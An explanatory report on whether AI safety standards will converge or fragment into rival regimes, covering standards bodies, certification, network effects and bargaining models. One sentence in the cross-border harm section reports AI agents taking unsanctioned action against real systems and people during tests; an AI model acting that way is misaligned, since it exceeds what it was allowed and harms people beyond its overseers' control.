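# Will AI safety standards converge globally or fragment into rival regimes?

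## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

An AI safety standard is a written specification for making, describing, managing or testing an AI system, with the aim of limiting the harm it can do. Lifts, electrical wiring and medical devices have had safety standards for generations, but those for AI are recent. Many organisations are writing them at the same time: the companies that build the models, national and international committees, government laboratories, and legislators who hand part of the technical work to the committees. It is an open question whether one set of rules will apply worldwide or several will coexist, each with its own tests and paperwork.

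### Standards, regulations, principles and company policies

A document is a standard if two competent teams following it should end up doing much the same thing. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022), a handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that the World Trade Organization makes the same distinction, calling voluntary documents standards and mandatory ones technical regulations. The WTO's definition also requires approval from a "recognized body", which would exclude a test that every leading AI company runs only because its rivals do. A practice that most of the market follows although no authority has adopted it is a de facto standard, and much of AI safety practice is of this kind.

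Many of the best-known standards ensure compatibility, so that one firm's charger fits another firm's phone. A safety standard instead limits harm, and it can work well in one country while neighbouring countries use a different one.

A regulation is law, and breaking it carries penalties. The main example in AI is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Act was published in July 2024, was amended in 2026, already applies in part, and takes full effect in 2028.

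Principles are vaguer than either. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, one of which is to invest in robust security controls. Two companies with very different security measures could both claim to follow that principle, and it would not settle which of them was right. This vagueness is also why different countries can so easily adopt similar principles. Robert Dickens, a lawyer interviewed in *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), finds the core principles behind the EU's AI Act very similar to the UK government's five (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress), but finds "very substantial inconsistencies" among the new laws in different countries. Agreement on principles is therefore weak evidence of agreement about what companies have to do.

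A company policy is a rule that a firm writes for itself and can change at any time. The safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies making the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are company policies. They become de facto standards only if other firms adopt the same practices.

### Four kinds of standard

Vocabulary standards define terms. The European standards bodies are preparing one for the AI Act, a technical report that StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes as an overview of key terms and concepts, with no requirements and no legal effect. Shared definitions matter because terms can diverge quickly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). American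 agencies now write about "SI systems" where European ones write about "AI systems", and they mean the same thing. The legal definitions have not changed for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so American compliance staff have to work with two vocabularies.

Management-system standards apply to an organisation rather than to its AI models. They cover who is responsible for what, which records to keep, and how to review and correct mistakes. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in 2023. Europe now has its own, EN 18286. It gives AI providers a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote the standard. A company can keep perfect records and still release a bad model, but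 these standards are meant to make that less likely and to help people find the cause when it happens.

A test method specifies how to measure something. One example is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 24 November 2026 and that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system's help and what they can do without it, and measuring it matters most for dangerous tasks, such as making a weapon. A test method does not by itself set a limit on acceptable uplift.

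A performance threshold attaches a pass mark to a test. China's national standard for the security of generative AI, GB/T 45654, includes such thresholds. According to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions, the developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. Testers draw 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent, or 285. A second bank of at least 500 legitimate questions guards against models that pass by refusing everything. Testers sample 300 of these, and the model may refuse at most 15.

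Even a threshold this specific is imprecise. If the 300 questions are drawn at random, a model that would refuse only 93 per cent of all such questions still passes about one time in ten. Strictness, meaning how much safety a rule demands, depends on which questions are in the bank as well as on the percentage. Two countries could agree on a test method and still set quite different pass marks.

### From rule to certificate

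If the EU AI Act's duties were in full force, a company whose model ranks job applications for employers across the EU would have to run a quality management system, among other things, because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. The Act states that duty in general terms, and the standard EN 18286 breaks it down into things a manager can do and check.

The company starts with evaluation, a test of what the model can or will do, run by a set method. It might give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the ranking changes. Evaluation is currently the weakest step in the process. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, told a 2026 conference that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good" (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). *Standards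 for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists AI's stochastic behaviour (the same input can give different outputs) and its dependence on data among the reasons it is hard to standardise.

The next step is conformity assessment. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a United Nations training text, defines it as the procedures for testing a product against mandatory regulations or voluntary standards. Evaluation produces evidence about the model, and conformity assessment is the judgement that this evidence, together with the company's records, meets each requirement. Sometimes an outside body must make that judgement, but the AI Act lets providers of hiring tools make it themselves.

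In certification, an independent body examines the company and issues a certificate stating that it meets a named standard. Our company has no legal duty to get certified, but it may want to because a large bank will not buy the tool from a supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

An audit is the inspection on which a certificate is based. Auditors read the records, interview staff, and check that the company does what its documents describe. They do this before the certificate is issued and again at intervals afterwards. The repeat audits matter more for AI than for most products because if a company retrains its model in spring, the previous autumn's evaluation describes a model that is no longer in use. In AI policy, people also use "audit" loosely for any outside examination of a model, including an evaluation, so a law or pledge may use the word in either sense.

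### The bodies that write them

The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC run together. According to ISO, it was created in 2017 and its secretariat is ANSI, an American organisation. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes a programme that covers foundational standards, data, trustworthiness and uses of AI. Outside organisations with access to its documents include the OECD, the WTO, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry consortium known for AI benchmarks.

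The European equivalent is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. It drafts harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to support EU laws. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. Commission officials observe JTC 21's meetings but leave the drafting to the experts.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is influential because the US has no general federal AI law for companies to follow instead. A centre within NIST began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so documents written months apart may use different names for it. According to NIST's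 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing before and after a model's release.

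China, which outsiders tend to treat as one bloc, has several committees with overlapping roles in setting AI standards. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) identifies two as central: SAC/TC 28/SC 42 for AI, the national mirror of the international SC 42, and SAC/TC 260 for cybersecurity. TC 260 has a working group for AI security, which met in Zhuhai in spring 2026, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. A newer committee, MIIT/TC01, belongs to the industry ministry. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* says it aims to become internationally influential, and adds that the older AI committee had already produced more than 80 national and sector standards.

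The Frontier Model Forum is a private industry consortium that works under its own rules. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to share safety practices among frontier developers.

The last group is the government AI safety or security institutes, which test frontier models and publish methods but do not make law. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the most prominent, and CAISI is its American counterpart. The institutes have run joint tests and meet through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, the network first convened in San Francisco and later published a joint list of key practices and open questions.

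### Where a standard gets its authority

None of these bodies can make the whole world follow its standards. A standard has authority because the market uses it, a recognised committee adopted it, or a state or treaty backs it.

Market use happens without official action, when firms follow a standard because customers ask for it or competitors already do. Committee adoption gives a standard legitimacy, since national members have debated the draft and voted, but it does not oblige anyone to follow the standard or guarantee its quality. adamleonsmith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". State backing can mean a law that refers to the standard, or a government that buys only from suppliers who meet it. Treaty backing means that states have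 bound themselves to use or recognise a standard. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers comes close to this in a general way, since it obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

A standard can gain legal effect without any change to its text, as EN 18286 did within a few months. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation gives a company that follows the standard a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must treat the company as meeting the matching parts of the Act unless they can prove otherwise.

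Standards move from committees into law because this suits both legislators and companies. Legislators lack the expertise to write test procedures and can't amend a statute each time the procedures improve, so they borrow from the committees. Companies would rather follow a text with legal force than guess what a court will accept. Chinese regulators also refer to TC 260's specifications when they enforce AI rules. NIST's framework has moved the other way, from a government office into ordinary company practice.

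Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, Europe can adopt an international standard whole, and the Commission prefers to rely on international texts where it can. For the AI Act, however, it asked for a new standard, even though ISO/IEC 42001 seemed the natural candidate. It judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires. As a result, there are now two management-system standards for AI that cover much the same ground.

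### What is at stake

The immediate effect of separate rules on a company is duplicated work. Our hiring firm can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have to document its compliance with EN 18286 if it wants the legal presumption in Europe. At the conference White covered, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who heads the OECD's AI division, warned of compliance costs, barriers to selling across borders, and stifled innovation. The OECD exists to promote co-operation, so its officials are likely to stress these problems, and she gave no figures. Still, it is hard to dispute that separate rules add to them.

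A dangerous AI system could harm the public because no set of rules covers it. The harmonised EU standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do. CAISI's tests of frontier models also rest on voluntary agreements. Formal standards therefore currently cover the most capable models, whose failure could do the most damage, less thoroughly than software that sorts job applications.

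Governments also want standards to serve their own interests and values. CAISI's official duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards", and NIST wants its part in the network of institutes to promote practices that "reflect American values". The Commission hopes harmonised standards will let the EU set global benchmarks. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Mulrenan, says AI governance in China is closely tied to state control and the integrity of content, and that individual rights come second. A refusal test based on those priorities may suit Beijing. A government that treats political criticism as protected speech could borrow the test's method, including the number of questions (300) and the 95 per cent threshold, but it would have to write its own questions.

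## What would count as convergence

If a government borrowed China's refusal test but wrote its own questions, the two countries would share a method but have very different rules. Some people would call that convergence and others fragmentation, so both terms need definitions.

Here, a regime means the rules that apply in one country or bloc and the bodies that enforce them. Two regimes are converging when a company that complies with one needs less and less extra work to comply with the other. They are fragmenting when that extra work grows. The comparison has to run in both directions, because a company that meets the stricter rules may already meet the looser ones, while a company that meets only the looser ones may have a lot left to do. Convergence doesn't necessarily mean more safety, since two regimes can converge by both requiring very little.

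The extra work can come from differences in five things:

- **Terms.** Do the same words refer to the same things?
- **Requirements.** Does the company have to do the same things?
- **Test methods.** Would two laboratories, each following one regime's rules, run the same test?
- **Acceptance.** Does each regime accept test results and certificates from the other?
- **Strictness.** How much safety does the rule demand, and does anything happen to a company that falls short?

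Legal force comes under strictness here because a firm can ignore a recommendation, however demanding, at no legal cost.

### How the five come apart

Rules that use different terms can impose similar requirements. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, maps 127 requirements from five jurisdictions. The federal, Ontario, Quebec and Alberta rules use different legal terms and call for different documents, but they address much the same functions, such as risk assessment, transparency and recourse. One control, such as an AI governance committee, can serve several sets of rules at once. However, a team designing a unified framework has some incentive to find overlap, and almost any two rules match if described abstractly enough.

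Shared terms can also hide different requirements. Suppose two laws both require a "risk assessment", but one uses ISO's definition of risk (the effect of uncertainty on objectives) and the other uses the EU AI Act's (the probability of harm combined with its severity). A company's hiring tool wrongly rejects good applicants, but the company fills its vacancies anyway. The company may see little risk to its objectives under ISO's definition, but it would have to assess the harm to the rejected applicants under the EU's, so two honest assessments of the same tool could be quite different.

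The gap between California and the EU is wider still because they use different categories. California's Senate Bill 53 attaches duties for frontier developers to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Neither has a direct counterpart in the EU regime, according to a comparison cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A developer therefore can't simply reuse its California incident report in the EU.

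Two regimes can share a test and disagree about who passes. If a second country adopted China's refusal test, with the same questions, but lowered the pass mark from 95 per cent to 90, a model that would refuse 93 per cent of all such questions would pass about 98 times in 100 there, compared with about one time in ten in China. Sharing the test still saves most of the work, since a laboratory can run it once, report 279 refusals out of 300, and let each regulator apply its own pass mark. But the laboratory has to report the score, because a certificate marked only "pass" is no use to a country with a higher pass mark.

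The EU and South Korea already differ in this way over which models carry extra duties. Both measure the computation used in training, in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside Korea's class. Even a model above both thresholds might escape the Korean duties if it does not meet Korea's other conditions.

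*The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) defines mutual recognition as each government setting its own standards while pledging to admit goods that meet the standards of their country of origin. If Japan and Canada did this for hiring tools, a Canadian developer could sell in Japan by meeting only Canada's standards. Japan's own rule would be as strict as before, but some tools sold there would be only as safe as Canada requires.

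Two blocs could have the same definitions, duties, tests and pass marks, yet each could insist that its own laboratories do the testing. Someone comparing the texts would report complete convergence, but developers operating in both blocs would have to pay for testing twice.

### Harmless variety and rival regimes

Most of these differences only cost money, and sometimes not much, because a developer can often sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. For this report's purposes, differences are harmless when one product can satisfy both regimes and regulators in each will consider evidence from the other. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Brookings' write-up of a 2026 expert dialogue, similarly distinguishes interoperability, in which systems exchange and use each other's information, from compatibility, in which distinct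 rules coexist and countries keep their policy differences. It treats interoperability as a sensible aim for technology but favours compatibility for laws and organisations. Confusing the two can make a contested political choice look like a technical necessity.

One way regimes become rivals is when meeting one regime's rule makes it harder to meet the other's. Suppose another country adopts the design of China's test but moves many of the forbidden political questions into the bank of questions a model ought to answer. If enough questions move, no single model can pass in both countries. The developer has to maintain two versions, and a change that improves the score in one country lowers it in the other.

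Blocs could instead refuse each other's test results. They may distrust the laboratories or want to protect their own testing industry. Frontier models add another reason, since a thorough evaluation can require deep access to the model, and a government that regards the model as a strategic asset won't want a rival's laboratory to have that access. If governments also reject tests that their rivals ran at home, they have no way to share evidence that the other side will accept.

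Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought existing divergence was mostly about language and infrastructure, and much less about underlying goals. If they are right, shared vocabularies and comparison tables would fix a good deal of it. But shared goals don't rule out rivalry. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds broadly the same main objectives in all the jurisdictions it studied. These include preventing harm and protecting rights, but also national security, industrial policy and digital sovereignty. Two governments that both pursue digital sovereignty have a reason to refuse each other's certificates.

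### What a count of shared rules can measure

In November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation around the world, compared 935 requirements from 84 AI laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions with nine international frameworks. The requirements with no international counterpart include registration (telling the authorities about a system) and licensing (needing their permission to offer it). It isn't surprising that international frameworks leave these out, because a committee or group of governments can describe a good evaluation but only a state can refuse a licence.

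A requirement that exists in only one jurisdiction is different from two requirements that contradict each other. In drug regulation, *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by labelling pairs of American and European requirements on the same topic as agreeing, diverging, or covered on only one side. A one-sided requirement is usually harmless for a company. If only one government requires AI systems to be registered, for example, the company registers there and does nothing elsewhere. The gap may matter more for the public, since the other government may not know the system exists. Sorting the pairs takes judgement. Two sets of annotations agreed at a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but it leaves some doubtful cases even in a mature field.

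How finely researchers divide AI rules heavily affects how much overlap they find. Digital Policy Alert's earlier study, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* by Giardini and Fritz (2024), compared 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. It translated the OECD's five AI principles, which governments broadly share, into 74 regulatory requirements. Governments gave the principles different priority, concentrated on accountability and fairness, and used different requirements to implement the same principle. Even where two governments had chosen the same requirement for the same principle, differences of detail hindered interoperability. The same rulebooks can therefore be correctly described as convergent when compared by principle and as a patchwork when compared by clause.

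Counting the topics that rules cover, however finely, doesn't measure how strict the rules are. Schwab and colleagues come closest because they recorded legal force as well as subject. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, which suggests convergence on topics, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. The EU and Brazil have more than half of the 85 binding provisions, with 26 and 18 respectively.

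Some individual countries are just as lopsided. Japan has 25 provisions, none of them in hard law. The United Kingdom has 44, more than most, and 12 of them are binding, but none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Instruments that cover evaluation typically name a mechanism, such as testing or audit, without stating the standard it should meet, so two countries that both require "evaluation" in this way have agreed on the topic but not on a standard. The survey leaves out defence, and it also leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, so it can't show whether the countries with the most at stake are any closer to agreement.

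A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, supports the same conclusion with a cruder method. It scores 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on how they treat each of 29 kinds of AI risk, and the average is 0.64. When the risks are grouped into eight broad domains, 58 per cent of the combinations of instrument and domain get no attention, 30 per cent get only a mention, 10 per cent have substantive provisions, and 2 per cent have provisions with enforcement. A simple count of topics would treat the other 42 per cent as covered, although about seven in ten of those are only mentions. The scores are judgements made under one scheme, published with their reasoning so that others can check them.

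### Whether common rules are worth having

Economists disagree about how much governments should harmonise product rules in general. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the WTO, wants trade negotiations to bring the rules closer together, because firms that face a different rule in every market have to make several versions of a product and lose economies of scale. The legal scholar Alan Sykes argues that complete harmonisation is very rarely a good idea, because countries differ in income, culture and appetite for risk.

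Grossman and colleagues built a model to find out when each of them is right. In the model, people in two countries prefer different versions of the same products. A firm can make one version for home and another for export, but its fixed costs rise with the difference between the two. Shipping is costly, so each firm sells more at home and designs mainly for its home market.

If a product affects only the person who buys it, the versions that firms would choose for profit are also the best ones for the world as a whole, so governments need no common rules. They still need to restrain themselves, because each can gain by imposing awkward rules on imports, which shifts firms and production to its own territory. A promise to treat imports and domestic goods alike doesn't stop this, because a government can write neutral-looking rules that suit its own firms. Mutual recognition does stop it,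 provided each government may issue at least two standards, one for what its firms sell at home and one for what they export.

The result changes when products also harm people other than the buyer, as an unsafe car endangers other drivers. Buyers ignore that harm, so the most profitable design is no longer the best one, and mutual recognition fails in two ways. Firms that can choose among several recognised standards will pick the most profitable. A government can also attract more firms by moving its export standard a little closer to what its firms would like, while people abroad live with the extra harm. Governments then have to negotiate the content of the rules. The best rules in the model still aren't identical everywhere. Imports face somewhat more lenient standards, because adapting costs exporters more relative to their sales, and a tariff steers buyers away from imports.

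Grossman and colleagues suggest that countries negotiate standards directly where harm to others is severe and rely on mutual recognition for the rest. This arrangement would be much less uniform than a single global rulebook, and it partly supports both Lamy and Sykes.

How far this carries over to AI depends on the kind of standard. Their summary for VoxEU, an economics site, describes an earlier version of the model, which covers standards that differ without being better or worse, such as rules on windscreen wipers. They acknowledge that it explains little about pollution or labour rights, where most people agree that less harm is better but countries differ over how much to spend on reducing it. The published version also allows for differences in quality. AI safety includes both kinds of standard. Which political questions a chatbot should decline is largely a matter of local preference,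 but most people agree that it should not help make a biological weapon.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further than Sykes. With the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries writing incompatible rules, it no longer treats global governance as the goal and denies that fragmentation is a failure. Its main reason is that AI's effects appear where organisations use it, in credit decisions, diagnostics and city budgets, and each of these settings needs its own rules. That is persuasive for hiring tools, because the harm falls mostly on applicants in the country where the employer uses the tool, and employment law already differs from place to place. But the argument doesn't show that incompatibility itself does any good. The article expects the companies that learn to navigate fragmentation to shape AI's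 future, and those are likely to be the ones that can afford a large legal department.

Giardini and Fritz see divergence as an opportunity, because governments can learn from one another's attempts. Since nobody yet knows which evaluations predict real harm, a single world standard adopted now could spread one mistake everywhere. Many of the people a common standard affects may also have little say in how it is written. Participants in the Brookings dialogue pointed out that civil society groups and small organisations have little access to ISO's processes, and that non-European bodies have little influence over European standards that may become the world's benchmark.

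### Harm that crosses borders

In the model of Grossman and colleagues, harms stay inside the country where people use the product, but many of the worst harms from AI would cross borders. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, and people can then do so wherever the model is available. They also note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. An agent with an internet connection can reach a computer in any country, including one whose government had no say in the testing.

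A country in that position depends on the rules and enforcement of the country where the developer works, because its own product rules can't solve the problem. It can ban a model from its market, but the ban won't protect its hospitals from someone who uses the model abroad. It also can't license or tax the developer.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly at Chinese institutions with some foreign contributors, asks countries to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", to coordinate checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, and to report incidents jointly. These steps require agreement on test methods and some willingness to accept other countries' results, but not identical laws.

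Incident reporting also requires shared terms. Suppose the same fault in a model causes a minor failure in each of five countries. Each failure may be too small to report, and if every country classifies incidents differently, nobody will notice that the five are related. The comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite finds that neither California's law nor the EU's provides a way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold, or requires near misses to be reported. In the World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

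Even when countries have comparable evidence about a model, they must still decide what happens if it fails a test. Each country can set its own pass mark for a hiring tool, but countries need a common minimum for models that could help someone build a weapon, because the most lenient country with a capable developer sets the level of risk for everyone. That minimum is also the hardest part to agree on, since the country that hosts the developer gets the jobs and revenue while the whole world shares the danger. Whether that country would sign up depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

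## Network effects and lock-in

Economists have studied contests between standards since the 1980s, mostly for products such as computers, telephones and video recorders. They found that a standard can become more useful as more people adopt it, and that a market where this happens may settle on a single standard without a government requiring it. If AI safety standards work the same way, one set of rules could displace the others even if governments never sign a treaty.

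### How a market settles on one standard

A standard has a network effect when each user benefits from others using it too. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of this benefit. A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people have one, and a computer that many people own attracts more software. Popular products are also easier to get serviced. Foreign cars sold slowly at first partly because buyers knew that fewer garages could repair them. For AI safety standards, the benefit comes mostly from servicing, since a company that follows a widely used standard can choose among more auditors, consultants and lawyers who understand it.

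In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth on its own and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. Each new user adds to that extra value, but less than the one before. Buyers have to choose before they know how many others will join, so they rely on the network size they expect. Suppose everyone expects one product to have a large network, worth 8 to each user, and an otherwise identical rival to have a small one, worth 3. The rival can sell only if its price is lower by at least 5. If it can't cut its price that far, everyone buys the product they expected to be popular, which makes their expectation correct. The rival would have won in the same way if buyers had expected it to be the popular one.

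The same products and costs can leave one firm with the whole market or several firms sharing it. Economists say a market tips when one standard's lead keeps attracting more users until nearly everyone uses it.

The model also predicts that firms with large networks or good reputations will tend to oppose making their products compatible with those of rivals, even when compatibility would raise total welfare. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. A government with a large regulatory regime may have a similar reason not to make its certificates interchangeable with a smaller country's, although governments have other aims besides market share.

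Even a better standard can fail to displace an old one. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explain how this "excess inertia" can arise when people can only switch gradually. Those who switch early lose the most, because they are incompatible with everyone who hasn't moved yet, so each person has a reason to wait. People can also switch when staying would be better overall, because they ignore the loss to those they leave on the old standard. This is called "excess momentum".

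Chance can decide which standard gets the early lead. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, finds that when a technology improves with use, the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone chooses rationally. Nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone, and ordinary policy measures may not shift market shares once they have settled. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that in Arthur's framework, random small events cause early fluctuations in market shares, and positive feedback magnifies them.

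An urn of coloured balls can illustrate positive feedback. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from one in two to two in three. Once there are a thousand balls, another draw hardly changes the odds. The mix settles at some unpredictable proportion, usually with plenty of both colours. One colour takes over almost completely only if the feedback is stronger, so that a colour with 60 per cent of the balls has more than a 60 per cent chance of being drawn next. Whether positive feedback produces a single winner therefore depends on how strong it is.

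### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in, which means staying with a standard because switching costs too much, even if a better one exists. Christopher Latham Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys of an early typewriter so that its metal type bars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, so the layout was still easy to replace. Some newer machines had no type bars to jam, so their makers could use a more sensible layout, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

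David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted by its inventors to Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Makers could change a machine's keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily relearn a layout, so makers switched to QWERTY. David identifies three conditions for lock-in: parts of a system have to fit together, the system gets cheaper to use as it spreads, and people make investments that are hard to reverse.

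He also argued that the market had chosen the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) argue in *The Fable of the Keys* that there is "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of the argument published in the magazine *Reason*, examines the Navy study. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines and became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the study used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group and averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent and, according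 to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran a keyboard test for the US government, conducted the Navy experiment himself.

Laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), also support this conclusion. They found no cases of participants staying with an inferior product. This is only modest evidence about real markets, because a laboratory session can't reproduce decades of training and habit. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), David dismissed his critics' classification of path dependence as of limited use to historians and potentially misleading about policy.

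The critics of the Navy study have the stronger argument, but the market did settle on one keyboard and keep it. Whether markets tend to settle on bad standards is still disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people will move to a better standard when the benefits exceed the cost of switching. That is more plausible for keyboards than for AI safety, because a typist with a bad keyboard feels the loss every day. A company using a weak safety standard may save money while other people bear the harm, so it has much less reason to look for a better one.

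### Two blocs choosing a standard

A simple game shows when two blocs, A and B, would end up with one standard. Each bloc gets 4 from using its own standard and 2 from using the other's. If both use the same standard, each also gets g, which represents gains such as shared auditors and less duplicated paperwork. The difference of 2 represents the drawbacks of giving up its own standard, including rewriting guidance and losing influence over later revisions. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

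| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4 + g, 2 + g | 4, 4 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 2, 2 | 2 + g, 4 + g |

Suppose g is 1. If A keeps its own standard, B gets 4 by keeping its own and 3 by adopting A's. If A adopts B's standard, B gets 5 by keeping its own and 2 by adopting A's. B therefore does best with its own standard whatever A does, and the same is true of A. For any g below 2, two separate standards are the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither bloc can do better by changing its choice alone.

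Now suppose g is 3. If A keeps its own standard, B gets 4 by staying separate and 5 by joining, so it joins. A would likewise join if B kept its own. For any g above 2, either shared standard is stable and two separate standards are not. Both blocs prefer a shared standard to separate ones, but each gets 7 if the shared standard is its own and 5 if it is the other's.

The blocs might still fail to agree. Simcoe and Watson's *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (2019) analyses a general version of the same game, with a private benefit b from using one's preferred technology (here 2) and a coordination benefit c (here g). Besides the two stable agreements, the game has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, picking its own technology with probability (b + c)/2c. When g is 3, each bloc insists on its own standard five times in six, and they match about 28 per cent of the time.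 Each gets 4.5 on average, less than the 5 it would have got by giving way. Simcoe and Watson use "fragmentation" for this outcome, in which everyone wants a common standard but the contest over which one to adopt prevents it. They expect talking to be enough to reach agreement when b is small. Agreement is much harder when each side has already spent heavily on its own version.

Committing early to its own standard helps a bloc only if g is large enough. When g is 3, the bloc can expect the other to follow, but when g is 1, the other will keep its own standard however early the first one moves.

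When g is between 1 and 2, the blocs' combined payoff is higher with one standard, but they won't adopt one without help. Two standards give them 8 in total, and one gives 6 + 2g, which is 9 if g is 1.5. But under A's standard, A gets 5.5 and B gets 3.5, so B would rather keep its own and get 4. A could pay B between 0.5 and 1.5 to switch, and both would gain. Once paid, however, B would do better to return to its own standard, so either the payment must depend on B's continued use of A's standard or a binding agreement must prevent B from leaving.

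Rivals can agree on a common standard without paying each other if it includes something from each side. The two camps in the 1990s contest over faster modems settled on a standard that contained technology from both. Blocs could similarly write one text that includes clauses from each side, so that each gives up less.

### Why splintering persists

Simcoe and Watson use "fragmentation" for cases where a few rivals each hope to set the common standard. Forking occurs when one side wants compatibility and the other doesn't, as when AOL blocked competing messaging services from connecting to its own in the late 1990s. Splintering occurs when many separate choices leave too many standards, and no single party can fix this by switching.

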